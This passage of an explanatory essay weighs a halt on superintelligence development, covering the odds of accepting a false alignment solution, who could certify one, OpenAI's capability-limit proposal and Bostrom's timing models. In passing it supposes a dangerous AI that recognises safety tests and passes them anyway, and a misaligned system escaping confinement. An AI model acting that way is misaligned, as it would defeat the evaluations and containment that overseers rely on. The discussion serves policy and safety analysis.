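Extending the halt from 20 years to 40 raises the chance of finding a true solution by only about three percentage points, but raises the chance of accepting a false one by 15. With these numbers, a halt of any length has at most a 25% chance of success. If researchers never accepted a false solution, the chance would keep rising towards 50%. Yudkowsky's hundred-years remark amounts to a guess that researchers would almost certainly accept a false solution.

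If acting on a false solution kills everyone, better checking can therefore save more lives than faster research. Doubling the rate of true discoveries would raise the chance of a true solution within 20 years to 32%, but leave a 47% chance of a false one. Halving the rate of mistakes would raise the chance of a true solution only to 26%, but cut the chance of a false one to 33%.

After 20 years without a solution, the estimated chance that the problem is solvable would also fall, from 50% to 27%. Even with perfect checking, the chance of success in the next ten years would then be only 11%, compared with 20% in the first ten. These figures assume that researchers keep working in the same way. New concepts or smarter people could improve the odds again.

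### Who could certify a theory

Scher and colleagues suggest several exit conditions but leave the details open. Alignment researchers might need a years-long record of solving related problems and an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments might also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, proposed a shorter list of conditions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts that the institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably.

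Consensus in a small field is weak evidence of success, because a few dozen people who trained together might all be making the same mistake. A track record would be better evidence, but it would come from systems too weak to take over. Proof checkers could verify the theorems, but not whether the definitions were the right ones.

Governments have certified some things they could not fully test. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, its weapons laboratories relied on simulations and partial experiments to judge whether the bombs would still work. They had data from more than a thousand earlier explosions, and the two laboratories that designed the weapons could check each other's conclusions. During a halt, governments could similarly pay separate teams to look for flaws in any proposed alignment theory, but those teams would not have a comparable record of full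 tests.

Tests on the actual system would be of limited help. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models a safety test that a system fails with a probability equal to its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% chance would pass ten such tests in a row about 35% of the time, and one with a 20% chance would do so about 11% of the time. The safer system would therefore be only about three times as likely to pass all ten. A system that recognised the tests might pass them all even if it were dangerous. In any case, a halt would forbid developers from building the dangerous system they would need to test.

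The final decision to end a halt would be political. MIRI's draft gives control of the treaty to a council initially made up of the United States and China. Belrose expected any debate over lifting a pause to become a culture war with little connection to the research. Governments could make that less likely by agreeing early, before anyone has a theory to defend, on the evidence they would need.

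In *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a different way to decide when development can continue. AI companies would agree on limits to how capable AI can become relative to people, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

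Under this plan, certifiers would judge one modest step at a time, using evidence from the step before. If danger increases gradually, this is much easier than judging a theory meant to cover every possible superintelligence. The plan also puts the burden of proof on developers, as MIRI would. If developers could never demonstrate adequate safeguards, an enforced limit would become a halt.

But Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which could help show that a model had reached a limit but not that the safeguards worked. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

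Companies' voluntary delays give engineers time to fix known faults, but they are still far too short for developing a new alignment theory. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic is postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

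### What delay is worth if no theory comes

A halt could be worthwhile even if it produced no theory. If superintelligence would have killed everyone, a 20-year halt would give people 20 more years of life. Governments could also use the time to deal with dangers a theory would not remove.

A halt would deprive people of whatever superintelligence would have done for them in those years. Bostrom compares building it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the risk that it kills everyone is *x*, launching immediately gives an average of 1,400(1 − *x*) years, which is more than 40 whenever *x* is below about 97%.

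If waiting never makes the launch any safer, then by this calculation going ahead is better unless disaster is almost certain. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is almost certain with anything like present methods, so they could accept the calculation and still want a halt. The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would let people live very long lives. If it added only 20 years to the average life, launching would be worthwhile only if the risk of disaster were below 33%.

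Waiting is easier to justify while safety is improving. On Bostrom's assumptions, with a risk of 20%, another year's delay increases life expectancy if it cuts the risk by at least about two percentage points. That threshold is probably too high for a short delay, because the model gives someone with 40 years left a 2.5% chance of dying each year, while 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate, a cut of about half a point would be enough. A halt of several decades would lead to more deaths per year, because the people waiting would grow old.

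Bostrom finds that the longest delays make sense when safety improves slowly but steadily. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers would learn fastest from the real system. MIRI would object that a misaligned system might not stay confined while researchers studied it.

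Bostrom says older people should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less time to wait. Haggstrom, who is 58, writes in *full speed ahead* that he fears AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Medical progress during a halt would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would harm them less than a ten-year delay would now. The medical AI that MIRI's draft permits might help bring treatments that slow ageing sooner.

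All these calculations count only people who are already alive. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that he left out the perspective of reducing existential risk, and that a full judgement would have to include it. Anyone who also cares about future generations could accept a very long delay for a small reduction in the chance of extinction. If alignment theory were at an impasse, though, that reduction would have to come from something else, such as better institutions or more capable researchers.

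Belrose thinks the global powers needed to enforce a pause would make permanent tyranny more likely, which she also counts as an existential risk. Scher and colleagues agree that governments could abuse the powers their treaty would give them to track chips, training runs and researchers. They still think the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company might leave one to ten people in control of it.

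Their reply is strongest if alignment is likely to succeed soon, since nobody would control a misaligned superintelligence. It gets weaker the longer the halt lasts. If a halt carried a 0.5% chance each year of turning into a lasting tyranny, the chance would be about 2.5% over five years and 14% over thirty. The yearly chance could also rise if methods improved despite the ban, because governments might then have to choose between letting the halt fail and inspecting people's home computers.
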